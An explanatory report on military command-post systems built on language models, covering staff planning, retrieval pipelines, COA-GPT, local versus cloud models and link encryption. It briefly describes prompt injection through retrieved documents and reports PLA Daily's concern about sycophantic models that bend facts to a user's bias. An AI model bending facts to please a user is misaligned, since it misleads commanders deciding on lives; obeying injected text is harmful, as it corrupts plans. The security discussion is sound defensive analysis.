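# Military command-post systems built on large language models: encryption, human oversight and security risks

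## What a command post does and where a language model enters

A command post is the headquarters, fixed or mobile, from which a commander and staff direct a military unit. Staff officers there collect reports, keep a shared map of friendly and enemy forces, prepare plans and send out orders. Much of this work is reading and writing under time pressure, and armed forces, including those of the United States and China, have begun to give parts of it to large language models (LLMs), the kind of software behind ChatGPT. The models summarise reports, answer questions about documents and draft plans. They also create new ways for military information to be leaked, corrupted or misread, in a place that an enemy already has strong reason to attack.

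### The staff and the plan

Only the commander has the authority to command, while the staff informs the commander, works out the details and passes on the decisions. Command and control (C2) is the exercise of authority over assigned forces, together with the people and systems that carry it out.

Lynch (2026), in *The Army Needs to Build Better Command Posts*, describes large American command posts as connected tents, vehicles and generators, often with a map at the entrance to help people find their way. Staffs gather in one place because they plan better face to face. In Ukraine, Lynch argues, Russian forces would destroy such a post before its crew had finished laying the cables. Lynch would rather hide headquarters underground or in civilian buildings, split among several if necessary. A dispersed staff has to work through shared digital maps, chat and data links, so it depends on software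 far more than a staff in one tent does.

The US Army plans by a set routine, the military decision-making process. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, stresses that staffs need time and training to do it well. The U.S. Army's *FM 6-0* (2015), a manual for commanders and staffs, lists seven steps:

1. Receipt of the mission. An order arrives from a higher headquarters, or the unit sees that it needs a new plan.
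2. Mission analysis. The staff works out what the unit must achieve, what stands in the way and what forces it has.
3. Course of action development. The staff drafts several courses of action (COAs), which are candidate plans for the mission.
4. Analysis and war-gaming. The staff plays each COA through against the enemy's likely moves.
5. Comparison. The staff scores the COAs against chosen criteria.
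6. Approval. The commander picks one, with or without changes.
7. Orders production, dissemination and transition. The staff writes the order, sends it to the units and hands the plan to the people who will run the operation.

The Army has replaced that edition, as the U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs* announced, but the seven steps remain.

*Risk-Decision Methodology* (Brender, 2025) lists five tests that a course of action (COA) must pass before planners compare it with others: suitability (it would accomplish the mission), feasibility (the unit has or can get the means), acceptability (the result is worth what it takes to achieve), completeness, and distinguishability (it differs from the other COAs). In Brender's example, planners compare ways to keep enemy air defences quiet. Artillery fire might do so for sixty minutes and a deception for thirty, so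 artillery ranks first on that criterion, which the planners then weight against the others. Brender complains that many staffs instead write the one plan they expect the commander to want and add two throwaways. This is wasteful because a sound plan that the commander rejects can still serve as a fallback or a believable deception. An LLM can produce three plans with little effort, but they may differ only in wording.

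### The bridge example

In an invented example, a brigade has orders to hold the west bank of a river. At 05:40 a drone crew reports about thirty enemy vehicles, including tanks, on the road to the only bridge in the area that can carry armour. The vehicles are perhaps half an hour away. An officer in the brigade command post asks the system for three courses of action (COAs) to keep the column from crossing.

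The system looks up the brigade's orders, the latest reports from its units and the engineers' file on the bridge. It then returns three plans: send a tank company to block the western end of the bridge, shell the column while it is still on the road, or blow up the bridge. Sending the tank company would leave another sector thinly held. Shelling the column would require its current position and some assurance that no civilians are near it. Blowing up the bridge would also stop the brigade from crossing later.

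The software has helped here with mission analysis and drafting courses of action (COAs), and it could help compare them. The commander still decides which one to approve. Half an hour leaves little time for anyone to war-game three plans properly. That lack of time is the main reason the system is attractive and also the main reason to worry about it.

### What the model does with the request

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. The software cuts text into pieces about the size of a short word, computes how likely each possible piece is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It produces summaries, answers and plans all in this way. The procedure does not guarantee that the text is true, and a plan may assign a task to a nonexistent company in the same tone as to a real one.

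The weights are the numbers inside the network, often many billions of them. During training, the network predicts the next piece of text over enormous amounts of text, and each error shifts the weights a little. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed. They are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Some developers publish their weights. A military buyer can then run a commercial model on its own equipment, on a network with no outside connection, as IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) explains.

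A language model's weights are fixed after training, so they contain no information about this morning's events. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies such information by fetching relevant passages from a document store and giving them to the model with the question. The search usually relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a passage means. Software computes a list for each stored passage in advance and one for the question when it arrives, then ranks the passages by how closely their lists point in the same direction as the question's. A common measure of this for two lists *a* and *b* is the cosine similarity, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

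In a simplified example with two numbers per embedding, the question "Can tanks cross the bridge?" might become (0.8, 0.6) and the engineers' note on the bridge's load limit (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, so their similarity is their dot product, 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the system gives the note to the model. A notice about meal times at (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0 against the question, so the system leaves it out. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

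A RAG system's answers are only as reliable as the documents it retrieves. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some American service members objected to a Pentagon chatbot because it drew on cached Google search results by default, which they feared would contaminate its answers.

An agent is a model that can call tools and take several steps towards a goal. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for instance for a map search or a fuel calculation. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's text, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. Depending on which tools its operators have connected, an agent can change a record or send a message by mistake, whereas a chatbot's mistake has no effect until somebody acts on it.

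### Earlier planning aids

Planning software is older than language models. Between 1996 and 2002 the US Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for the Course of Action Display and Evaluation Tool (CADET). It ran on a laptop and expanded a rough course of action into a detailed schedule. It used programmed rules to break each task into smaller ones and predict the enemy's reactions. It also assigned units and routes and estimated fuel, ammunition and losses. In one test, nine serving officers graded schedules for five scenarios without knowing which ones CADET had produced. The grades for CADET's schedules and the manual ones were statistically indistinguishable. Teams of officers had spent about sixteen person-hours on each manual schedule, while one person using CADET needed less than half an hour.

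Deep Green, a DARPA project of the late 2000s, concentrated on the war-gaming step. The commander drew up a plan on a screen, and a simulation projected how it might turn out.

Machines have therefore been able to produce respectable plans quickly for about 25 years. Language models widened the range of input they can accept. CADET needed the units, the main activities and a digital map in a set form, and it covered only the kinds of task that its programmers had modelled. An LLM can take the drone crew's message as they typed it, a long order from division or a question that nobody foresaw. But an engineer could inspect the calculation behind CADET's fuel estimate, whereas an LLM's estimate may be only plausible wording unless the system sends the sum to a calculator. Even CADET was criticised for obscuring how it had arrived at a plan.

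### Four kinds of system

News reports tend to put four different things under the heading of military AI.

An office chatbot drafts text, summarises documents and answers questions for office staff. The main American one is GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon opened in December 2025. According to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026), it had passed 1.7 million users by the end of August 2026 and offered Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, for unclassified work only. Officials do not intend these models for combat, but that boundary is not firm. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps has already used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order for an exercise. The Pentagon told Congress that nine writers took six weeks to do a job that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. Those figures do not show how good the order was.

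A planning assistant takes a description of a military situation and returns courses of action (COAs), or criticism of COAs, for the staff to work on. COA-GPT, a US Army research prototype, is a planning assistant, and so is the system in the bridge example.

A command-and-control (C2) platform brings together reports, maps, messages and orders. It hosts many applications, and a planning assistant may be one of them. The US Army is building a platform called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). Host (2026), in *5 Major Developments in the Army’s Next Generation Command and Control*, divides it into four layers: transport (the communication links), infrastructure, data and applications. According to DVIDS's *Army leaders*, an Army announcement of July 2026, the new system replaces separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with one body of shared data. Lawrence (2026), in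 *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, reports that in September III Armored Corps became the first unit to give up an older network for NGC2 under the Army's new fielding process.

Many companies help build such a platform. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) reports that the defence company Anduril leads the shared data layer, with Palantir and Raft as partners, while Lockheed Martin leads the work for one of the first two divisions. Nine companies have contracts worth $93.6 million to write applications for it, according to Ceder (2026), in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*. A language model is one part among many from different suppliers, and how large a part depends on where it runs. Colonel Chris Anderson, who manages data and AI projects for the Army, says in Heininger (2025), *Army teams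 with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, that AI at the strategic level has almost unlimited storage and computing power, but that a foxhole is "an entirely different story". A brigade that has lost its link to the rear may have to use a smaller model.

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the Pentagon, is the other large American platform. It grew out of a 2017 project to recognise objects in drone video, and it now draws on more than 150 data sources and proposes which weapons to assign to which targets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Language models were added later, along with tools for querying documents and building agents. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that every Marine command may now use it, that Marines file their situation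 reports through it, and that officials credit it with helping to find and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in 96 hours. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that it is also used for logistics, readiness and budgeting, so it is no longer only a targeting system.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. A C2 platform can come closer to this than the word "support" suggests. DVIDS's *Two Divisions team on NGC2 transformation* (2026) describes a digital fire mission during an exercise in Hawaii. Sensor data entered the shared data layer, an artillery application picked them up, and the fire direction centre calculated the firing data and sent them to the guns. People chose which weapon to use. In the 4th Infantry Division's exercises, Heininger writes, models nominate targets and the commander decides whether to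 order fire. The human decision keeps such a chain from being an autonomous weapon, but little of the difference remains if that decision becomes a formality.

This report covers the planning assistant and the platform around it. It includes office chatbots when staffs use them for planning. It does not cover autonomous weapons, which raise separate questions.

Less is public about the Chinese equivalents, and much of it comes from purchasing notices. IANS, citing a report by two US House committees, describes a January 2026 notice seeking servers to support an "intelligent command information system" with two Chinese model families, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. The notice shows what the military wanted to buy, which may not be what its headquarters use. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises one explanation for the demand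 from Georgetown University researchers, that China's leaders distrust their own chain of command and hope decision software will make up for a lack of combat experience.

### Security, sound advice and human judgment

Security engineers commonly try to protect three properties. Confidentiality means only people with permission can read the information. Integrity means nobody has changed the data or the software without permission. Availability means the system works when its users need it. At the bridge, confidentiality fails if the enemy reads the three plans, integrity fails if an intruder alters the load limit in the engineers' file, and availability fails if jamming cuts the brigade off from its model at 05:45. These aims can conflict. Locking every terminal after a suspicious login protects the plans but may also prevent the staff from using them.

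A system can have all three properties and still give bad advice. If the thirty vehicles are decoys, the drone report can arrive secret, unaltered and on time and still be wrong. The model may also have the correct load limit and still route the brigade's heaviest tanks over the bridge. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that PLA Daily, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, called for action against models that alter the facts to match a user's biases. If the officer's request makes it clear that he or she favours blowing up the bridge, such a model may make the other two COAs look worse than they are, even if no intruder has tampered with the system.

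Human judgment is another separate requirement. Even very accurate advice would not settle whether to destroy a bridge that civilians depend on and that the brigade may want to use next week. That decision depends on what the commander is prepared to give up, and the commander has to answer for it. The commander's approval also does not fix a faulty plan. A commander who has half an hour to choose between three well-written options, and no time to open the engineers' file, can approve one without having checked any of it.

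## How the system turns reports into recommendations

Ordinary software handles most of the steps between the drone crew's message at 05:40 and the three plans on the officer's screen. The language model is used only near the end, and the earlier steps determine which documents it receives. If they miss the engineers' file on the bridge, the model will base the plans on whatever it learned about bridges in training.

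Few armed forces publish the details of such a chain. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) describe one in a system meant for image analysts of the Brazilian Air Force, who identify radars and antennas by comparing reconnaissance photographs with a technical manual. The system runs offline and answers questions about the manual. It does not write plans, but a planning assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) needs much the same steps, so the bridge example can use the Brazilian system's numbers.

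### From message to searchable passage

Ingestion means loading documents and reports into the system in a searchable form. The Brazilian design ingests manuals and regulations, which rarely change. A brigade would load its orders and the engineers' file in the same way, but the drone report needs a live feed that keeps the time, the place and the name of the reporting unit attached to the text.

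An account in Small Wars Journal describes how a team prepared documents for an AI agent on Vantage, the US Army's data platform. One collection held documents a division staff had written, from receipt of the mission to the rehearsal. Another held the higher headquarters' intelligence and operations summaries from earlier years. The team also converted doctrine manuals, including material on Chinese tactics. Much of what such an agent reads is therefore the staff's own paperwork, including any mistakes in it.

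Some information never reaches the system. In Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller*, Dan Tadross of Scale AI, who dealt with such data as a Marine, gives the example of a rerouted aircraft. Nobody had collected the reason for the change because it was in a chat system. An engineer's warning about a cracked bridge pier could be lost in the same way. Connecting more sources helps, and US European Command went from about three live sources to about 200 in eight to ten months. But more sources also mean more reports of the same thing.

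The Brazilian software removes duplicates by stripping extra spaces from each passage, computing a short fingerprint of the result, and dropping the passage if it already has that fingerprint. This catches a message forwarded twice, but not two differently worded reports of the same column, one from the drone crew and one from an observation post. A model that receives both may count sixty vehicles instead of thirty.

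The software also cuts each document into passages of 1,024 tokens, the word-sized pieces of text that a language model works with. Each passage is roughly 750 words of English and shares 128 tokens with the one before it. An order of 9,000 tokens becomes ten passages. Because of the overlap, any stretch of up to 128 tokens appears whole in at least one passage. If the engineers' file gives a load limit and the next sentence says that it holds only at low water, the two stay together. If that condition comes three pages later, it falls in a different passage, and the model may get the limit without it.

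Diagrams need separate treatment. One program extracts any text in the image, a small vision model writes a caption, and the system stores both with the text around the diagram. If the vision model misread a sketch of the bridge, the incorrect caption would look like any other stored passage.

An embedding model called BGE-M3 then turns each passage into a list of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding. The database stores each embedding with the document's title, the page number and an identifier, so that an analyst can later trace an answer to its page. Embeddings can leak the text they represent, so the database needs as much protection as the documents.

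### Twenty candidates and five places

When the officer asks for three courses of action (COAs), the system computes an embedding of the request and retrieves the twenty passages whose embeddings are closest to it by cosine similarity. This search is quick but rough because the system computed the passages' embeddings before the request. A note on one bridge's load limit and a note on the next bridge downstream may have almost the same embedding.

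A second model, the re-ranker, takes the request together with each candidate passage and scores how well they match. It can detect when the request concerns one bridge and the passage another. It is too slow to run on the whole store, so it scores only twenty candidates. The system discards any that score below 0.1 and passes on at most five of the rest, because language models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt. Five full passages come to 5,120 tokens.

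Five passages may be enough to answer a question about the diameter of a radar reflector, but a plan draws on more. The bridge request requires six documents: the division's order, the drone report, the engineers' file, the tank company's position, the artillery's ammunition state and the restrictions on firing near civilians. Information about the enemy's habits would add to these. A planning assistant would have to allow more passages or run a separate search for each part of the problem. The first search also sets a hard limit. If it returns twenty passages, the re-ranker cannot recover the one ranked twenty-first. Where users hold different clearances, the system must also remove any passages the officer is not cleared to read.

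To save time, the Brazilian system keeps search results in memory for an hour, or until someone changes a document. This makes sense for manuals, but with live reports every new message would have to count as a change. Otherwise, if the drone crew reported at 05:50 that the column had split in two, an officer who repeated the question would get a plan against the column as it was at 05:40.

### Prompt, answer and order

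The system next assembles the prompt, the full text that it gives to the model. Dantas and colleagues build it from five parts:

1. standing instructions, which require the model to keep to the supplied passages and name its sources
2. up to 15 rules drawn from users' feedback
3. the retrieved passages
4. up to 100 earlier turns of the conversation
5. the new question, with an image if there is one

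The model receives all this as text to continue, so a hostile sentence inside a retrieved document can act as an instruction.

The feedback rules are an easy way to adjust the system without retraining it. During testing, a reviewer marked down an answer and commented that target descriptions should always use numbered lists. The software added the comment to later prompts, and within two turns the answers had numbered lists. The paper doesn't describe a second person approving such a comment before it becomes a rule. This hardly matters for layout, but an officer in a command post might write "always put the artillery option first" after artillery worked well one morning, and the comment could bias plans for quite different situations.

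The model then generates its answer, which appears on the screen piece by piece, with references to the manual. Each reference lets the analyst open the cited page but does not guarantee that the sentence agrees with it. Dantas and colleagues leave automatic checking of this agreement for future work.

Their design stops there, and the analyst writes the report. In the brigade command post, the three plans would appear next to a map and the officer would start correcting them. If the first plan uses a tank company that division took away yesterday, the officer replaces it with another company, which takes longer to arrive, and asks the system to redo the timings. The commander chooses a plan, the staff turns it into an order, and someone with the authority releases it. The order may still contain some of the model's wording, including sentences that nobody had a reason to question.

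### What four analysts and ten questions can show

Dantas and colleagues tested the system with ten multiple-choice questions about electromagnetic waves and antennas. Four Air Force analysts took the same test and could consult only the manual. The system, running the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, got eight answers right in 7.1 minutes, while the analysts took 26.5 minutes on average.

The system answered eight of the ten questions correctly, equal to the lowest score among the four analysts. The paper's abstract describes this as matching the human score, but the other three analysts answered all ten correctly. The analyst who got eight was also the fastest, at 15 minutes. The system took 7.1 minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer. When it also had to justify its choices in two to four lines, which an analyst would need in order to check them, it took 20.3 minutes, longer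 than the fastest analyst.

Dantas and colleagues ran three models in both ways:

| Model | Letter and justification | Letter only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion weights | 8 of 10 in 20.3 min | 8 of 10 in 7.1 min |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14 billion weights | 8 of 10 in 38.0 min | 8 of 10 in 23.7 min |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 5 of 10 in 7.4 min | 7 of 10 in 0.5 min |

The smallest model answered two more of the ten questions correctly when it did not explain itself. Dantas and colleagues suggest that an early mistake in the explanation leads to a wrong final answer. That could be right, but they also changed a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words, and ten questions are very few. A model that gets eight of them right might have a true success rate anywhere between about 49% and 94%.

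No analyst used the system during the pilot. The analysts wrote a target report by hand and rated the mental demand at 6.0 out of 7, which suggests they would welcome help, but nobody has yet measured whether the system helps. In a planned trial, the same analysts will repeat the report with the system. The pilot also did not include a run with retrieval switched off, so it is unclear how much searching and re-ranking contributed to the scores. The pilot did show that the whole chain can run on one laptop without a network, and how long it takes there.

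### COA-GPT

COA-GPT, the US Army research prototype, writes plans, and its published version does so without searching documents. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) put everything the model needs directly into the prompt: the mission, the terrain, and a list of all friendly and enemy units with their types and coordinates. The prompt includes only a few sentences of doctrine, which name the forms of manoeuvre and the main offensive and defensive tasks.

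The prompt also requires the model to give every friendly unit one of two commands: move to a point and fight whatever is on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit. The model must explain why each plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable from the others, which covers four of Brender's five tests. The explanation is therefore the model's argument that its own plan passes those tests.

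The model returns its answer in a fixed format that other software can turn into commands. However, the sample answer in the published prompt uses a command, `move_unit`, that is not on the prompt's list of permitted commands. A system that passes a model's output to other programs needs a check that rejects any command that is not on the list.

The commander sees each plan as a drawing on a map with a short description, picks one and asks for changes in plain language. The model then writes a new version. After the commander approves the plan, the software simulates it and reports the result.

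Goecks and Waytowich tested this in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, with units adjusted to resemble real ones. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river with four bridges, destroy seventeen enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The game's built-in software controlled the enemy, which never feinted or changed its plan. Enemy ground units held fixed positions at the three main crossings and fired at whatever came into range, while one aviation unit flew a set patrol.

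A side gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for each unit that retreated across a bridge and for each of its own units destroyed. A unit that crossed, destroyed one opponent and was then destroyed still added 10 points, so a plan with heavy losses could score well.

The comparison included two earlier methods based on reinforcement learning, in which software improves by playing the scenario repeatedly. Each had one version that took images as input and another that took lists of unit positions. The better method started from one human demonstration and went through about 112,000 simulated battles. The comparison also included a human expert, who played 15 games with a mouse and keyboard.

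COA-GPT needed no such training and produced a plan in seconds. With text input and no human feedback, its average score was higher than that of every reinforcement-learning version. The variant that also received a map image only matched them at first, but outscored them after feedback. The best version's average score was 3.4% below the human expert's. It also lost more friendly units than the other methods, while the expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemy units.

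Goecks and Waytowich suspect that the test's design caused the losses. COA-GPT gave each unit one command at the start and could not change it, whereas the expert and the reinforcement-learning software steered their units throughout. Their explanation is reasonable, but the experiment does not separate the effects of rigid control and poor planning.

To treat all plans alike, Goecks and Waytowich gave the model the same two feedback messages each time. The first told it to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second told it to assign one bridge to the scout and split the remaining ground units into two groups, one for each enemy artillery unit. These messages supplied a good part of a battle plan, so some of the improvement is due to the person who wrote them. The feedback does show that the model could carry out a commander's instructions, which is useful.

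Each version of COA-GPT produced five plans, and each plan ran ten times. Because the game is mostly deterministic, the ten runs of a plan come out much alike, so the fifty runs for each version are closer to five independent results. The models behind COA-GPT, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4 Vision, date from 2023, and current ones are far more capable. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a present-day version would plan.

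According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the Army has kept developing COA-GPT and included it in Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large experiment at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026. Leaders can now show what they want by drawing on a shared map, and researchers can swap the system's components without rebuilding the rest. The laboratory still calls it a testbed. It hopes to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but its announcement was published during the exercise and contains no measurements. The system could plausibly draft a plan in seconds, but checking the plan, war-gaming it against an enemy who reacts and making a decision take longer.

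### Rules and simulation around the model

Suppose the tank company in the bridge example needs 25 minutes to reach the western end, and the enemy column needs 30. In COA-GPT, the language model has to account for this while it writes the plan, and the simulation tests the plan only after the commander has approved it. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes a design in which other software handles such questions before the commander chooses a plan. The design assigns a suitable tool to each step of the planning process. Park works at South Korea's defence ministry and Kim at the country's Agency for Defense Development.

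The language model's main job is to read the order from higher headquarters and identify the tasks it states, the purpose behind them and the tasks it implies. In the example, holding the west bank is a stated task, and keeping control of the bridge is an implied one. Simple programmed rules are enough for the first survey of the terrain, and mapping software then overlays high ground, rivers, roads, obstacles and weather.

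Other software estimates where unseen enemy units are. It starts from the enemy's doctrine, which might place artillery behind hills and command posts on high ground along the main line of attack. It fits this pattern to the terrain and corrects it with reports from drones and scouts. The resulting map shows observed enemy units in solid lines and inferred ones in dashed lines. The thirty vehicles on the road would be solid, and an artillery battery presumed to be behind the next ridge would be dashed. This distinction is easy to lose when a language model turns the map into a sentence such as "enemy artillery is behind the ridge".

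Once the system has generated several friendly plans, a simulation plays each one against the most likely enemy plan and estimates its chance of success and its losses. The commander sees the comparison and an explanation of where each plan gained or lost an advantage, then makes the decision.

An engineer can inspect such a system piece by piece. If the simulation has the tank company arriving too late, someone can look up the speed and route the simulation used, much as with the older planning tool CADET. But each step builds on the one before, and Park and colleagues themselves warn that a faulty mission analysis is likely to produce faulty plans. The simulation also concentrates on the enemy's most likely plan. If the thirty vehicles are a feint and the real crossing is ten kilometres upstream, all three plans could do well in the simulation and fail in practice.

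This proposal has not yet been tested. Park and colleagues write that present AI can generate all possible courses of action, given good data on routes, forces and the enemy, but they offer no experiment to support this. They also list supplying the data and validating the models among the unsolved problems. If a combat simulation has not been checked against real combat, the success rates it produces can be wrong even when they are given to two decimal places.

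### A distant large model or a small one at the front

All these designs need a computer that can run the model, and if it is far away, an enemy will try to cut the link to it. The published version of COA-GPT sent its requests to OpenAI's models over the internet. For secret material, the United States has used separate clouds. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, lists Anthropic's Claude as running from November 2024 in a cloud graded Impact Level 6, which covers secret US defence information. Such a data centre can run the largest models and serve many headquarters at once, but a brigade cannot use it if jamming cuts the link.

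In a 2025 Defense One broadcast reported by Nextgov, Tadross said that in a war against an enemy with advanced electronic warfare, a forward unit could not radio its higher headquarters. He suggested running a smaller model on a laptop. The communications problem is real, though Scale AI sells this kind of software and so has an interest in the solution.

The laptop in the Brazilian tests had 32 GB of ordinary memory and a graphics card with 8 GB of its own. Even at four bits each, 14 billion weights fill 7 GB, and the model needs more memory to run. The two larger models did not fit on the card, so the laptop had to keep moving data between the two kinds of memory. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, did fit. It took about three seconds per question when it answered with only a letter, but it made more mistakes than the larger two.

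Two to four lines of justification added about 79 seconds to each answer from the larger Qwen model. At that rate, three plans of twenty lines each would take 20 to 40 minutes, and the enemy column is half an hour away. A stronger computer in a vehicle would be much faster, but it needs power and cooling and is harder to hide.

Training can make up for some of the difference in size. The Chinese paper *面向舰载航空枢纽作业解析的领域大模型构建方法* describes a local model that turns descriptions of aircraft carrier flight operations into structured data. Its developers trained Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, on the output of a larger cloud model. They also added a store of reference material and past cases, and checks on the answers. The average score rose from 13.3 to 18.4, which was better than many cloud models and comparable to human experts. The cloud model is needed only for training, so the local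 model can run on the ship without it. This was one narrow task, however, and the model might be of little help with other tasks.

A Chinese system for battalion commanders is also said to cope with jamming. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) reports that the system recalled vital data with over 90% accuracy in a simulated landing, but this second-hand account gives too little detail to judge the test.

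A local model also cannot restore missing information. Jamming that cuts off the data centre may also cut off the drone crew, and the laptop will then keep planning as if the column were still where it was at 05:40, half an hour away. A brigade can prepare by using the large model to write and store several plans for the bridge while the link still works, then using the small model to adapt them. The screen would then have to show which model wrote each plan and the time of the latest report behind it, because a plan based on old information reads just as well as a fresh one.

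## Encrypting links, stored data and keys

When the officer asks a model in a distant data centre for three plans, the request and the answer travel by radio, and anyone with a receiver in range can record both. Encryption keeps the plans from the enemy by making the messages readable only to someone who holds the key. Authentication establishes who is at the other end of a link and that nobody has altered a message on the way. Without it, the enemy could pose as the drone crew and send the column down the wrong road. A digital signature is a form of authentication that other people can check later. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. If the commander signs the order to blow up the bridge, both the engineers and an investigator a year later can confirm who gave it.

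Encryption alone does not provide authentication. With some ciphers, changing one bit of the encrypted message changes the same bit of the decrypted one. An enemy who knows where a standard report gives the number of vehicles could then alter that number without reading the rest. Authentication would expose the change. Neither encryption nor authentication stops an authorised user from seeing more than they should.

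### How two stations agree on a key

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The usual cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), whose strongest version, AES-256, has 2^256 possible keys, a 78-digit number. AES is fast and adds little to the length of a message. But both stations need the same key, and they cannot send it unprotected over a link that the enemy may be recording.

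Public-key cryptography solves this problem. In the Diffie-Hellman exchange, two stations agree on a secret in public:

1. Everyone, including the enemy, knows a large prime number *p* and a number *g*.
2. The command post picks a secret number *a* and sends *A* = *g*^*a* mod *p*, the remainder when *p* divides *g*^*a*.
3. The data centre picks a secret number *b* and sends *B* = *g*^*b* mod *p*.
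4. The command post computes *B*^*a* mod *p*, and the data centre computes *A*^*b* mod *p*. Both get *g*^(*ab*) mod *p*.

With *p* = 23, *g* = 5, *a* = 6 and *b* = 15, the command post sends 8, the data centre sends 19, and both arrive at 2. An eavesdropper who has seen 5, 23, 8 and 19 still needs *a* or *b*, and finding either means solving the discrete logarithm problem. This is easy here because there are only 22 values to try, but for a 3,072-bit prime no published method lets an ordinary computer do it in a useful time. The elliptic-curve version (ECDH) replaces powers of *g* with multiples of a point on a curve. Designers of radio systems like it because it gives about the same security with 256-bit numbers.

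The key exchange does not show who is at the other end. An enemy station in the middle could agree on one secret with the command post and another with the data centre, then read every message it passes along. Each side therefore signs its part of the exchange and sends a certificate, which is a statement signed by a trusted authority that the public key belongs to that station. The two stations then derive AES keys from the shared secret and use them to encrypt the traffic.

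### A Portuguese design

Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro built and tested a system of this kind, called NC2S, with the Portuguese Army (*Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs*, 2025). NC2S, which is unrelated to the American NGC2, links commanders, ground control stations and unmanned vehicles. In the bridge example, it would carry the drone crew's traffic. Many commercial drones use a protocol called MAVLink, which has no authentication or encryption, so NC2S runs a small program at each end that wraps the drone's messages in protected ones.

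Before a mission, the staff gathers all the equipment in a secure place, where an offline authority gives each station a private key and a certificate for the elliptic-curve signature scheme ECDSA. To connect, two stations open a session with mutual TLS, a version of the protocol that secures websites in which both ends present certificates. The station that opened the connection then presents a credential, signed by the commander, that lists what the station may do. Finally, the two stations use the ECDH key exchange to derive two session keys, one for each direction.

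From then on, every message carries the time and a 16-byte tag, which the sender computes from the message, the time and the session key using HMAC. The receiver repeats the calculation and drops the message if the result differs. It also drops duplicates and anything outside a window of 400 milliseconds, so the enemy cannot replay yesterday's report of a column. The window is tight because a message took about 400 milliseconds to arrive over the tactical radio in the tests.

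The tag protects a message from alteration but does not hide it. Rebolo and colleagues leave secrecy to the radio's built-in encryption or a protected network connection, and list adding an encryption layer to NC2S itself as future work. If an operator ran the system over open Wi-Fi, anyone nearby could therefore read its authenticated messages.

If the enemy captures a control station, the commander broadcasts a list of revoked certificates, and the other stations close their sessions with the captured station. Each station accepts new connections only while it holds an unexpired list, so the enemy can't get a captured station accepted indefinitely by jamming the broadcasts. However, if jamming cuts off a drone crew until its list expires, the crew's station will also refuse new connections from its own side.

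### What a quantum computer would break

A sufficiently large quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem, including on elliptic curves, and factor the large numbers behind RSA, another common public-key method. No such computer exists yet, and Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reports that as of October 2025 quantum computers could not crack any real-world key. However, estimates of the quantum computing resources needed for an attack keep falling. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* describes a paper of 23 November 2026 in which researchers used AI to make a theoretical quantum attack on 2,048-bit RSA more efficient.

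The parts of NC2S would fare differently against such a machine:

| Part | What it does | Against a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA certificates | Prove a station's identity | An enemy could forge them |
| ECDSA signatures on credentials and revocation lists | Grant and withdraw permissions | An enemy could forge them |
| ECDH | Produces the session keys | An enemy could recover the keys |
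| HMAC tags | Expose altered messages | The method holds, but its keys come from ECDH |
| The radio's symmetric encryption | Hides the traffic | Holds if the key is long and did not come from ECDH or RSA |

Replacing the session keys often would not help much. NC2S derives each new key from the original ECDH secret and a four-byte random number that one station sends to the other, so an enemy who had recovered the secret could derive the new keys too. AES-256 is much safer, because the best known quantum search would still need about 2^128 steps to find a key, far more than is feasible.

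Protecting secrecy is more urgent than preventing forged signatures. Forging a signature requires a working quantum computer at the time of the forgery, but an enemy can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it when such a computer exists. Security engineers call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The US National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the rules for protecting classified American networks, says that adversaries are already doing it, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports. Rebolo and colleagues assume that an enemy stores traffic for later analysis and that ECDH is secure. Both assumptions are standard, but ECDH may not remain secure for as long as the recordings last.

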